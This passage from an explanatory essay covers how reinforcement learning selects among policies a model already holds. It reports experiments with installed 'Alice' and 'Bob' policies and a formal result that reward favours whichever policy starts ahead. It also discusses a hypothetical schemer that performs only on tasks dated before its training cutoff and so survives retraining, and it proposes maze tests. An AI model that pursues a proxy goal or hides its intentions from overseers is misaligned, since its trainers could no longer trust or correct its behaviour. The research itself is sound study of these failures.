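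Barzdukas and colleagues set up a small experiment to observe this kind of selection. They fine-tuned a language model with about a billion weights to answer in one of two ways, with roughly equal probability. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers.

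The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero. When trained on label B instead, it came to answer as Bob. The model could answer the questions throughout, so training changed which policy it followed. The main pattern also held in three other models, the largest with 27 billion weights.

The mathematics shows what selection can and can't do. Let wᵢ be the probability that the model follows policy i, and rᵢ the average reward of that policy. Training raises

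J = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

In an idealised version where only these probabilities can change, Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. Learning therefore can't get stuck on a proxy if the intended goal earns even slightly more reward. They also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts ahead increases its lead.

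Suppose a model follows a proxy 60% of the time, the intended goal 10% of the time, and a useless policy the rest of the time. If the proxy and the intended goal both earn a reward of 1 and the useless policy earns 0, the proxy's six-to-one lead over the intended goal grows as training suppresses the useless policy. If the proxy earns 0.99 instead, its lead still grows at first, because training reinforces whatever the model already does often. Once the useless policy has nearly gone and the model follows the proxy 95% of the time, the balance shifts toward the intended goal, but at less than a hundredth of the speed at which it first shifted away.

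So pretraining could remove the need for stepping stones and still leave the outcome dependent on whatever gave one goal its early lead. The reply also applies to scheming, since pretraining text includes many stories and essays about machines that hide their intentions.

Selection can't supply a policy that is missing from the mixture. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues gave a model three policies, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions moved the model to the matching policy each time, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. The researchers had in mind a schemer that behaves well only on tasks from before its training cutoff. The experiment shows how such a policy could survive repeated training, but not how it would arise, because the researchers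 put it there.

That is also the main weakness of the evidence for the reply. Barzdukas and colleagues installed the policies by fine-tuning and made most of them announce their names, and they say their examples may not resemble natural failures. We don't know whether an ordinary pretrained model already contains anything as complete as a goal for training to select.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

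The cheese mazes would be a good place to start testing this. An experimenter could place the cheese away from the corner in 1% of training levels, a share at which ordinary training still produces agents that seek the corner. A second copy of the same network could train on levels with the cheese in many different places until it reliably seeks cheese. Both agents would then play the original 1% mix. If they got the same reward, the mix would not require the intended goal. If the cheese-seeker got more, ordinary training would have missed a better solution that the network can represent.

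The next stage would continue training the corner-seeker on the unchanged mix. If the agent is on a misleading slope, it should keep seeking the corner however long it trains. If it is on a plateau with a faint slope, it should improve slowly, and larger batches should help by reducing the noise. A third agent would first learn both goals, with a cue indicating which to pursue, then train on the same mix without the cue, starting with a strong preference for the corner. If the pretraining reply is right, this agent should switch to the cheese much sooner than the corner-seeker, which never learned to seek cheese.

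The experimenter could then make the intended goal more complicated, so that the cheese counts only when two, three or four conditions all hold, while keeping the reward at stake the same. If missing stepping stones decide which goals networks learn, each added condition should delay the corner-seeker far more than the agent that already knew both goals. If both agents slow down equally, the cause is more likely to be weak pressure from the data.
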